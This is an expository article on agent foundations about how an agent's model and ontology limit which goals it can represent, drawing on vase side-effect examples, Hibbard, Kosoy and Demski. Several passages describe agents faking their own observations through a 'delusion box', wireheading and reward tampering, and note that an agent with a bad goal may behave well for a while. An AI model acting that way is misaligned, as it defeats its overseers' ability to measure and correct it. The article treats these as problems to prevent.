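# How an Agent's Space of Considered Possibilities Limits Which Goals It Can Represent

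## What it means for an agent to be able to represent a goal

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how well their outcomes serve some goal, such as a person, a chess program, or a warehouse robot. Real agents work with a simplified description of the world, which limits which goals they can represent. A chess program that describes the game only by the positions of the pieces can aim for checkmate but not for the opponent's happiness, because its description is the same whether the opponent is happy or unhappy.

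An agent's state space is the set of situations its model can tell apart. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things and states it uses to describe the world, such as pieces and squares, or rooms, doors and parcels. Its world model is the part of it that predicts how the world will change, including under its own actions. An agent that learns also has a hypothesis space, which is the set of candidate models, or candidate goals, that it can ever come to believe. State space and hypothesis space are easy to confuse, but they are different. A robot's state space may distinguish a whole vase from a broken one even if its hypothesis space contains no model in which driving fast breaks vases.

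The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A reinforcement learner tries to maximize the discounted sum of the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which an agent moves on a square grid. The states are the agent's positions, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A seven-by-seven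 grid has 49 states, one for each position, and the colour of the floor is not part of the state.

A goal can take several mathematical forms. One is a utility function, which takes a state of the world and returns a number for how good it is. *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), contrasts this with a preference ordering, which ranks states without numbers. A ranking isn't enough to decide between staying put and taking a gamble that might end well or badly, because the agent also needs to know how much better or worse the outcomes would be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form, in which a goal is a set of states and actions to reach now, next or eventually, and these goals can be chained into sequences. All these forms are defined over states, so a goal can't distinguish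 between situations that count as the same state. According to *Values*, an agent therefore has to specify its values in terms of its world model, which is typically a much reduced and lossy version of the world.

### The constant-on-cells test

Let S be the set of detailed states that a designer or an outside observer would use to describe the world. Let f be an abstraction, which maps each state in S to a coarser state in a set Z. A cell is the set of all detailed states that f maps to the same coarser state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets up learning so that the environment produces a detailed state s at each step, but the agent receives only f(s). Let u be a goal, which assigns a real number to every state in S.

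The goal u is expressible in Z exactly when u gives the same value to all states in the same cell. In that case, there is a function v on the coarse states with u(s) = v(f(s)) for every state s.

We can prove this in both directions. If such a v exists, two states in the same cell have the same f(s), so v gives them the same number, and therefore u does too. Conversely, if u is constant on each cell, we can define v(z) as the single value that u takes in cell z. The proof doesn't depend on learning, data or intelligence, so a more intelligent agent with the same cells has the same limit.

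Counting dimensions also shows how much is lost. A goal over n detailed states is a list of n freely chosen numbers, so the goals form an n-dimensional space. An expressible goal has only one free number for each of the k cells, so when k is smaller than n, the expressible goals form a lower-dimensional subspace. A goal drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the full space then has probability 0 of being expressible.

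This is less serious than it sounds, because people don't choose goals at random. Abel's example is an agent in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Its sideways position makes no difference to getting out, so an abstraction can merge all the positions in each row. If the hallway is 5 squares wide and 20 long, this reduces 100 states to 20, and the agent can still represent the goal of reaching the exit. If the goal also includes keeping off the wet paint along the left wall, the same abstraction can't represent it. Whether an abstraction is harmless depends on the goal, so reinforcement-learning theorists have sorted abstractions by what each type preserves.

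When an agent can't represent a goal exactly, the size of the error depends on how much the goal's values vary within a cell. If u ranges from a to b within one cell, the single number that minimizes the largest error is the midpoint, which is off by (b − a)/2 at the extremes.

### A delivery robot and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its way, the robot will probably knock it over. The paper's general point is that an objective about one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference about the rest. Vases have been the stock example of this problem since at least that paper.

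Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver parcels, and assigns +10 for a delivered parcel and −20 for a broken vase. The robot's model records only whether it has delivered a parcel.

| Detailed state | Designer's value | Robot's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, vase whole | +10 | delivered |
| Delivered, vase broken | −10 | delivered |
| Not delivered, vase whole | 0 | not delivered |
| Not delivered, vase broken | −20 | not delivered |

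Four states have become two cells, and in each cell the designer's values lie 20 apart. The goal fails the test twice over.

The robot now has two routes, both of which always get the parcel there. The careful route breaks the vase with probability 0.1, so a delivery that way is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 on average. The fast route breaks it with probability 0.6, so a delivery that way is worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 on average. The designer would rather leave the parcel undelivered than send it by the fast route. But the cell "delivered" can have only one value. In Abel's construction, that value is a weighted average over the merged states, and someone has to choose the weights. If they reflect an equal mixture of the two routes, the average is 3, and the robot values both routes at 3. Any small advantage for speed, such as the effect of discounting, then makes it choose the fast route. Having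 an inspector deduct 20 points after every breakage does not help, because the robot would receive +10 on some days and −10 on others for deliveries it cannot tell apart.

If the model records which route the robot took, the designer can partly work around the problem by setting the value of a delivery at 8 and putting a penalty of 10 on the fast route. The robot then ranks the routes correctly without any concept of a vase. The original goal is still inexpressible, because "delivered by the fast route" groups together outcomes worth +10 and −10. The penalty gets only the average right, and only while the odds stay the same. If someone moves the vase to another room, the robot still avoids the fast route, even though that route is now worth 10. It also keeps taking the careful route if someone puts the vase in the middle of it, and receives no penalty for breaking vases there.

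*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) applies this remedy to language-model agents. A reward that depends only on whether the task succeeded merges every path to the same outcome, so it cannot express a rule like "do not delete the database on the way". The agent can see the commands it issues, but the reward is defined over a space that leaves them out, and the test applies to that space too. *RLVP* adds a penalty, assigned by a fixed rule, for each forbidden action. On a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the agent issued about three times as many productive commands. Task success was 0.097 with the penalty and 0.122 without it, a difference within the noise. This is weak evidence that the penalty does not reduce success, because the model fails about nine tasks in ten either way. When agents were trained with the penalty but without the outcome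 reward, they learned to do nothing, and success went to zero in every run.

The designer does not need to know the right penalty in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes agents that learn a penalty from human feedback, even when they can observe the harm only through that penalty. The agent then reduces the harm as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance on its main task. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harms because it puts the main task first.

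### Three ways to end up with the wrong goal

Protecting the vase is an inexpressible goal for the robot above because its model does not include the state of the vase.

An agent with a better model, one that records vases, might have a goal that scores whole vases and broken ones. If the agent finds a vase that somebody has glued back together, its model can represent the glued vase, but its goal assigns no score to it. The goal is underspecified because it is defined only for the possibilities the designer thought of.

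The robot might instead learn its goal by watching a person deliver parcels in a building where no vase ever stood near a route. "Deliver" and "deliver without breaking vases" fit everything it saw equally well, and it settles on "deliver". This is a misidentified goal, because the robot could have represented the right one but the evidence did not single it out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) reports a simulation of nearly this case, in which a learner infers what a simulated person, Alice, wants from the state in which she leaves a room. The learner has a feature for broken vases, but the vase stands far from any sensible path of Alice's, so the learner gives the feature a weight near zero and then breaks the vase on the way to its own goal.

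People confuse the three failures because all three robots leave the same shards on the floor, but the remedies differ. The robot that misidentified its goal would benefit from further observation in buildings with vases near the routes. For the glued vase, someone must decide what glued vases are worth. Neither remedy helps a robot that cannot register vases at all, which needs a new distinction or a stand-in like the route penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly distinguish observing a side effect from recognizing it as one. For example, an agent may detect a scratch it has made on a wall without recognizing that anybody minds.

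### Having a goal and behaving as if one had it

Suppose the vase-blind robot takes the careful route every day because that route is level and saves its battery. To an onlooker, it behaves as if it cared about vases. People similarly say that a thermostat "tries" to keep a room warm, and there is an old dispute about whether being describable in this way is enough for having a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) traces one side to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, for whom attributing goals is a way to explain and predict behaviour, and the other to Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, for whom having a goal requires an internal representation of it.

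The constant-on-cells test concerns what an agent can represent, and an agent's behaviour can match a goal it cannot represent for as long as circumstances allow. Behavioural measures are still useful. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of, roughly, how unlikely it is that a policy performs as it does on a given utility function by accident. But the observer supplies the utility function, in the observer's own terms, and the battery-saving robot would presumably also score as directed toward sparing vases. Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal.

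Researchers decoded a coarse map from the internal activity of a language model agent that navigated small grid worlds. The map showed the agent's own position and the location of the goal, and they could also decode plans several steps long. Decoding shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model uses such information, working with a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had a list of small programming tasks to carry out in order. In 122 of its attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text), they found an encoding of the next task, which they could read about 90% of the time three tokens before the model began to write the code. When they transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually went on to write the same operation in C++. This is decent causal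 evidence that the model represented a goal, though a modest one. The prompt had spelled out every task, so the experiment concerns instructions the model had just received and not any standing aim of its own.

An agent's behaviour reveals a good deal about its world model if the agent succeeds at enough different goals. Richens and colleagues proved that one can reconstruct an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any agent that does reasonably well on sequences of up to N sub-goals. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the reconstruction of a probability P is off by at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))). For an agent that is only half as good as the best (δ = 0.5), with N = 101 and P = 0.5, the maximum error is 0.1. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and a policy without randomness.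 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to randomized agents, but with a less accurate reconstruction. The guarantee is weak for rare events, where the error can be large relative to P, so a quite competent agent can still have a poor idea of how often unlikely events such as breakages happen.

### Realizability

The hypothesis space can cause problems, just as the state space can. A learning problem is realizable if the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in, so for this learner, realizability means that the true environment has nonzero probability at the start.

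Without realizability, a Bayesian learner still has a limit on how much worse it can predict than any of its hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what is hard about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this bound. A hypothesis that starts with probability 1/8 can beat the learner by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits in total. But if all the hypotheses are bad, the bound doesn't ensure good predictions. The learner's probabilities can be badly calibrated, its estimates of hidden quantities can be wrong, and its beliefs can oscillate forever. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that when a single hypothesis is closest to the truth, the learner's belief settles on it, so the learner becomes certain of something false.

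The delivery robot also illustrates this. Suppose it can now see vases and has exactly the designer's goal, but each of its hypotheses assigns both routes the same breakage rate, which is 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6. If it uses both routes equally often, it sees breakages on 35% of its trips and becomes ever more confident in 0.35. It then values each route at 10 − 0.35 × 20 = 3, as before. The robot has no reason to prefer the safer route, even though its goal is correct, because it has no hypothesis in which the routes differ.

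A designer could add that hypothesis, but an agent smaller than its world generally cannot count on having the right one. *Embedded Agency* explains that because the agent is part of its environment, a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent and fit inside the agent. Making the agent larger does not obviously help. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, and the environment in this model always has more capacity than any agent within it. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the similar empirical claim that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive the full state nor represent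 the best action for every state.

*Embedded Agency* itself points out a gap in the size argument. A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, and so hold the right hypothesis in compressed form, but it would be unable to work out most of what that hypothesis implies. A Bayesian is supposed to know all the consequences of its beliefs, so this agent cannot use the right hypothesis in the way the theory requires.

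The problem is harder when other agents are involved. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's is not, so Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Finding a natural class that avoids this defect is called the grain of truth problem. *Embedded Agency* described a device called reflective oracles as a very general solution, but one that requires agents with unlimited processing power. Seven years later, Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open.

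Their own response is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment and have the learner judge each action by the worst case that the description allows. Suppose that, under the delivery robot's hypothesis, the careful route breaks vases at a rate of 0.1 and the fast route at some rate between 0.1 and 0.6. The worst case is then 8 for the careful route and −2 for the fast one, so the robot takes the careful route. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on a related principle, so far only for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Kosoy and Pathak have an efficient learner for one linear class of problems, and show that slight generalizations of that class are computationally intractable. Their framework still requires some partial description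 in the hypothesis space to be true. It also treats the reward as a known function of the action and the observed outcome, so if a robot's outcomes do not include vases, none of its worst cases includes a broken vase.

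## What preferences are about: observations, worlds, events or computations

The constant-on-cells test starts from a set of detailed states. In the vase example a designer chose that set, but a general theory of agents has to explain where it comes from. Theorists have proposed that a goal is a function of what the agent observes, the complete physical state of the world, the events the agent can describe, or the computations the universe runs. The proposals differ in which situations they merge, and therefore in which goals they make inexpressible.

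### Observations

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Although its hypothesis space is very large, its goal depends only on percepts, so it cannot prefer one world to another if both yield the same percepts forever.

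If a screen hides the vase and nobody ever looks behind it again, AIXI may still be 90% confident that the vase is broken, because its hypotheses are about whole environments. But that belief makes no difference to its preferences unless the broken vase affects some later reward. Many human goals concern things the person may never observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, and who may never see the result.

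An agent that cares only about its observations also has a motive to falsify them. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent write its own observations, and argued that such an agent would use it. A robot whose goal is to see an intact vase could tape a photograph of one over its camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats corrupting the inputs to a reward function separately from rewriting the function itself, and describes design principles that remove the agent's incentive for each.

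### Goals over a learned model

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to define the goal on the agent's model of the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), the agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. The model has internal states, some of which are latent variables, and z is one possible history of those states. The utility of h is then

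u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

The agent scores each possible state of the hidden facts and averages the scores, weighted by probability. If it thinks a vase behind a screen is whole with probability 0.9, and scores a whole vase at 10 and a broken one at −10, the average is 8.

The designer has to write u_q before the model exists. Hibbard therefore has the agent learn the model during a training period and then switch to a mature utility function. The designer writes this function in advance as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and an algorithm searches the learned model for something that matches it.

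One of Hibbard's examples has an environment with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r copies the last value of s, and v copies the last value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent observes s and v but not r. Its observations usually repeat every seven steps, and two true-or-false variables cannot produce such a cycle because they have only four combinations. The agent therefore has to add a third variable to its model. Its goal is to guess "the environment variable that is not observed", and this description now matches a variable in its model.

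The agent also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees of s and v. Its utility is the probability that its guess about r is right. Its model predicts that with the box on, it would lose track of r as the random reversals accumulated, so it gains nothing by switching the box on. A second example quantifies the loss for an agent that must predict a variable that takes a new random value every four steps. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it scores (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it would score 0.5.

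Both examples reward correct guesses, so the agent benefits directly from information. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. The formula protects the vase in a different way, by including the agent's own actions in the history h. A robot that has taped a photograph over its camera therefore knows it did so, and its estimate of the vase's condition does not improve.

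Defining goals over a model makes the right goal expressible, but a designer can still choose a bad one. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some utility functions over states directly assign high utility to self-delusion, for instance if the state includes what the camera shows and the function scores that. They get their guarantee against wireheading only by assuming that utility does not depend on the agent's self-delusion.

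The description may also match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard's agent may then fail, or keep learning in case a match turns up. This case resembles the vase-blind robot, except that the designer wrote down the right goal and the robot's learned model cannot represent it. Hibbard considers a model-based goal impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment, though he adds that nobody could write a sensible function of observations in that case either.

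### Rewards that the agent does not see

Hibbard's u(h) is a function of the agent's history, so two worlds with the same history get the same score. This need not change what the agent does. Kosoy shows that a designer can replace a hidden reward with its expected value, given the agent's history, without changing the expected utility of any policy. An agent that rewards itself by its best estimate of the vase's condition makes the same choices as one that cares about the vase. So a goal over histories can guide action as well as a goal over hidden states, if the designer includes the hidden states when calculating the expected reward.

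The replacement does change how we judge learning. Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy describes an environment with a starting state worth 0.5, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One of the agent's two buttons always leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and its observation is the same whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.9 and even odds on the two possibilities, an informed agent gets a total of 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, while the learner gets 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 whatever it does. If both agents are given the expected reward instead, the informed agent also gets 5, so the regret is zero.

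In this example, the agent knows the reward function exactly and can undo any mistake at the next step. Yet no amount of experience helps it, because no experiment could distinguish the two states, which have different values. Kosoy compares this to caring about the condition of a deity when that condition affects nothing.

Kosoy's remedy is to let goals depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. An *instrumental state* is a complete set of predictions about what the agent would observe under every policy it might follow from now on. Two situations with the same predictions are the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous and affine, meaning that the reward for a mixture of two states in proportions p and 1 − p is p times the first state's reward plus 1 − p times the second's.

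Suppose an agent stands before a closed box and looks only one step ahead. It can open a shutter, which shows either a paperclip or scrap, or pull a lever, which makes the box either rattle or stay silent. Its instrumental state is a pair (x, y), where x is the probability that opening the shutter would show a paperclip and y is the probability that pulling the lever would cause a rattle. The possible states fill a square. The reward R = x is legitimate and amounts to wanting a paperclip in the box. The reward R = x² is not legitimate, because it gives 0.25 to a state with x = 0.5, while a fair coin toss between a certain paperclip (reward 1) and certain scrap (reward 0) has an expected reward of 0.5, and no experiment can distinguish the two.

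Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions can equivalently be defined using experiments. Each such function has an experiment that is certain to end and a bounded way of scoring its results, with an average score equal to the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The agent need not run the experiment to get the reward. In Kosoy's fuller version of the box, the levers control machinery that can shape scrap metal into paperclips, mice inside damage things, and opening the shutter makes the machinery jerk and ruin the work. A paperclip maximizer should open the shutter occasionally to learn how well its methods work, and otherwise keep it closed. If its goal were to see paperclips, it would have no reason to keep the shutter closed over finished ones.

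These cells are finer than AIXI's. If the robot never looks behind the screen, a whole vase and a broken one there give the same percepts, but they are different instrumental states because looking would reveal the difference. Any model that predicts observations also determines the instrumental states, so the agent does not have to translate its goal when it changes its ontology.

Kosoy also proves a regret bound, for an agent that can see the full state but only as a label whose physical meaning it has to learn. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can tell the metals apart at a glance, but it doesn't know which is heavier until it does an experiment. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future, its average regret per step is at most a constant times

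∛( (τ + t) (D₁ + 1) (D₂ + 1) (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) ).

Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment that measures the reward, τ measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run, and D₁ and D₂ measure how rich the set of candidate reward functions is. The expression goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient agent does almost as well, on average over its prior, as one that knew the answer from the start. But the convergence is slow. Making 1 − γ a hundred times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of about 4.6, ignoring the logarithm. When the agent can see its reward, the corresponding bound has a square root, so it shrinks by a factor of 10.

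The theorem assumes that no mistake is irreversible, so it does not cover death. Death is also a problem for the definition. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If we represent death as a special observation that repeats forever, the predictions are the same however the robot dies, so all deaths count as a single instrumental state with a single reward. The robot therefore cannot prefer dying while the person escapes to dying while the person is shot. Kosoy considers letting the robot continue as a "ghost" that observes without acting, but calls this fragile. Allowing completely unobservable rewards would make it possible to express the goal, but the learning guarantee would be lost. A third option is an external adviser who knows which actions are dangerous. Kosoy thinks a guarantee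 is plausible in that case but has not proved one.

### Worlds

A goal over the world itself can cover the bodyguard example because it can assign different numbers to two worlds that differ only after the agent's death, or only where nobody will ever look. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a strong version of this view, called "reductive utility". Reductive utility has three premises.

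One view is that the possibilities an agent has beliefs about are roughly the possible physical configurations of the universe. On this view, the universe is made of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and a list of independent statements about that stuff settles everything else. Every cell then contains exactly one world, so any goal that depends on physical facts passes the constant-on-cells test.

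The second premise is that preferences are a function from these worlds to real numbers. An agent that knows all the physical facts therefore can't be uncertain about how good the world is. If it values beauty or consciousness, these have to be computed from facts about quarks, so the utility function must contain something like a beauty detector and a consciousness detector.

The third premise is that the utility function is computable. Demski represents a world as an infinite string of bits, one for each basic statement. A utility function is computable if some program, given a world and any margin of error ε > 0, halts and prints a number within ε of the world's utility. The reason for this premise is that an agent can hardly use a function it cannot evaluate, but the premise rules out goals that the first two allow.

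Demski's example of a utility function that no program can compute is the procrastination paradox. Pushing a button is worth 10, whichever day you do it, and never pushing it is worth −10. A world is a string of zeros with a 1 on the day of the push, if there is one. Suppose a program could compute this utility to within any given error ε. On the string of all zeros with ε = 1, it has to halt, so it reads only finitely many bits, say the first N, and it prints a number no higher than −9. The world where the push comes on day N + 1 has the same first N bits, so the program prints the same number there. But that world is worth 10, so a correct program would print at least 9.

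The same reasoning applies to any computable utility function. For every world and every ε > 0, there is some N such that all worlds with the same first N bits have utilities within 2ε of that world's utility. This property, called continuity, means that the remote details of a world can make only a small difference to its value. The discounted rewards of reinforcement learning have this property automatically. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first hundred steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total. Kosoy's instrumental reward functions are continuous by definition, so they also exclude the button goal.

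Reductive utility thus cannot express the button goal, even though the agent's space includes every distinction the goal requires. The worlds "pushed on day one million" and "never pushed" are in different cells. Only an evaluator that has to stop after finitely many steps fails to distinguish them.

Recoding the worlds does not easily get around this. If an extra bit at the front of the string were 1 when anybody ever pushes the button and 0 otherwise, a program could compute the utility by reading that bit. But Demski points out that a 1 followed by endless zeros would then describe no world, and no finite check would reveal that the string was invalid.

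One can also take the result as a point in favour of computability, because it rules out a paradoxical goal. Kosoy finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, partly because they can leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose that pushing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. Waiting one more day is then always better, but waiting forever is the worst outcome. Demski would settle for a policy with a bounded loss, such as pushing on day 100, which gives up only 0.01. Demski wants to keep such goals because, on this view, a theory of rational preference should not rule out preferences that people may have.

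### Events

Demski's alternative is to attach both probability and utility to events, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. An event is anything the agent can describe with a proposition, such as "the robot delivers the parcel". Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". If A and B cannot both happen, their utilities must satisfy

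U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Let A be "delivered with the vase whole", worth 10, and B be "delivered with the vase broken", worth −10. With the breakage rates from the earlier example, "delivered" is again worth 8 by the careful route and −2 by the fast one. The weights here are the agent's own probabilities, whereas in Abel's construction someone had to choose them. The value of a coarse event such as "delivered" therefore changes as the agent learns more.

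Someone who believes in worlds can derive this rule by giving each world a utility and averaging. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory takes the rule as basic. The rule constrains how the values of events relate to each other, and it holds for every way of dividing an event, so the value of the whole does not depend on the division. For example, "delivered with the vase whole" divides into cases where the owner is at home and cases where the owner is out, and each of these divides again according to the weather. A world would be an event that settles every question. The theory does not need such events, and its axioms assume that there are none.

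An agent can therefore value tables and chairs directly, without a table detector that works on quarks. When it learns about quarks, it adds new propositions and divides its old events more finely. The averaging rule limits the new values but doesn't determine them. If an event worth 10 divides into two equally likely halves, the halves could be worth 10 and 10, or 15 and 5. The agent still can't express a goal if it has no proposition for a distinction the goal requires, as with the robot that had no concept of a vase.

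An agent whose preferences are about events can also handle the button. Demski imagines an agent that gives probability 1/2 to never pushing it, 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. At the start, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After n days without a push, by Bayes' rule, the probability of ever pushing is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so expected utility falls to about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. These values are easy to calculate, even though the underlying utility function on worlds is not computable. "Push now" is worth 10 every day, so the agent pushes the button immediately.

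### Kosoy's objections and Demski's replies

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agrees that a utility function over microscopic physics is a mistake, because the agent would need a new one whenever its physics improved. She doubts that using events instead solves the problem. The theory assumes a set of propositions without specifying their language. A complete solution would have to specify that language, explain how observations change the desirability of propositions, and prove that agents built this way behave well.

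She also argues that Demski chose an easy probability distribution for the button. Suppose someone writes a random program by flipping a coin for each bit, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The chance of a push on any particular day is computable, because only finitely many programs can halt in n steps and one can run them all. The chance that the button *ever* goes down is the probability that a random program halts. This probability, Chaitin's constant Ω, is a standard example of a number that no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The prospect is worth 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, and no program can decide correctly, for every c, whether to trade it for a sure payment of c. So the difficulty that Demski removed from the utility function can come back in the probabilities.

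Demski's essay already contains part of a reply. Demski prefers a looser theory than Jeffrey and Bolker's, based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to claims that have not yet been proved or refuted. An agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not let an efficient bettor exploit it. Such an agent would always have an estimate of 20Ω − 10 and would improve it over time. Demski concedes that the agent's estimates are not guaranteed to converge to the truth about uncomputable questions. When delay brings real benefits, the agent might put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually push it. Demski thinks the standard for such cases has to be subjective. If people look at the agent and tell it to push the button now, the agent is misaligned and should learn from that feedback.

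This answers the objection that the agent would have no values to act on, but it does not show that those values would be good. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction does what Demski hopes.

Her other main objection is that one can keep utility functions without defining them over quarks. A utility function can apply to the world as described in the goal's own ontology, such as one of people and their activities. Physics matters only when the agent learns a finer model of how those things behave. If someone cares about people, their utility function includes a rough model of what a person is, and whatever fits the model counts as a person. In terms of the constant-on-cells test, Kosoy fixes the coarse states first and lets the detailed states change.

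Demski replied that this was one way of following the essay's advice not to make utility a function of the microscopic, but doubted that human values can be expressed in any single coarse description. People move between, for example, the concepts of classical economics and those of a hippie. The two describe different things, so reconciling them takes philosophical work that may never end. Demski also asked what ontology would suit someone who values beautiful things whether or not anyone sees them. Kosoy thought this preference was ill-defined as stated. In her view, reconciling economists with hippies is a problem about humans, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and an AI should learn how they change instead of expecting to derive the changes from mathematics.

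Demski also worried that an agent with only a coarse ontology would have to assume the worst about everything too fine-grained for that ontology to describe, and might refuse any unusual physics experiment in case it destroyed the world. Demski accepted Kosoy's reply that the agent's prior consists of many finer models, each compatible with the coarse one, so the agent can learn that moving an electron is harmless.

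Demski and Kosoy ended up closer than the essay's title suggests. Demski later said the essay had set up a false dichotomy by combining the claim that worlds are dispensable with the separate claim that utility need not be computable. Kosoy's coarse utility function is enough when the distinctions a goal needs are settled in advance. Demski's case for events is strongest when they are not, because an agent can always add another proposition to an unfinished description. But that case relies on a view of how people think, and no theorem yet shows that an agent designed to think that way would do well.

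### Computations

Kosoy claimed that utility functions can survive the ontology problem, and supported this with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she had developed with Alexander Appel. It starts from the idea that "something exists" means that a certain computation runs somewhere in the universe. On this view, a person is a computation that a brain carries out. An agent's goal is a function of which computations the universe runs and what their results are.

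The theory defines "runs" without mentioning hardware. It starts with all the conceivable answers to a set of computational questions, including wrong ones such as 7 × 9 = 42, and keeps only the answers that are compatible with the physical history of the universe. If 7 × 9 = 63 in every remaining possibility, the universe has run that computation. If 16 and 42 also remain, nothing physical ever depended on the answer, so nobody worked it out or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. A function called the *bridge transform* takes the agent's joint beliefs about physics and mathematics and returns beliefs about which computations run.

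Goals over computations don't depend on anyone's observations, so an agent can care about people it will never meet. It is also clear what it means for two such agents to want the same thing, because their goals are over the same kind of object. This is hard to define for goals over percepts, since each agent has its own percepts. But two worlds that run the same computations with the same results are in one cell, so goals over computations can't distinguish them. If an exact simulation of a person on a supercomputer runs the same computation as a brain, no goal in this theory can prefer the brain for its own sake, even for someone who thinks that flesh and blood matters in itself.

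The original theory also excluded a much more common kind of goal, one that ranks some worlds below an empty world in which no computations run. This restriction, the *monotonicity principle*, follows from how the theory treats uncertainty. Like the learners of Kosoy and Pathak, the agent judges each option by the worst case that its beliefs allow. Under the original bridge transform, the agent can become sure that a computation is running, because the physical world may depend on its result, but it can never be sure that a computation is *not* running, whatever it believes about physics.

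Suppose an agent cares about just two computations, one of which is its own bad experience in a red room and the other its good experience in a green room. Its designer writes down a loss for each case, where a higher loss is worse. The agent acts on the highest loss among all the cases in which at least as much is running. (The full theory also allows for dependence between programs, which this example ignores.)

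| What runs | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Red room only | 5 | 5 |
| Green room only | −3 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer nothing to the red room. The agent is indifferent between them because it cannot rule out that the red room is also running in the "empty" world. It also prefers both rooms to neither, against the designer's wishes. The top entry in the right-hand column is at least as high as the others whatever numbers the designer writes in the middle column, so the agent replaces the designer's stated goal with a different one.

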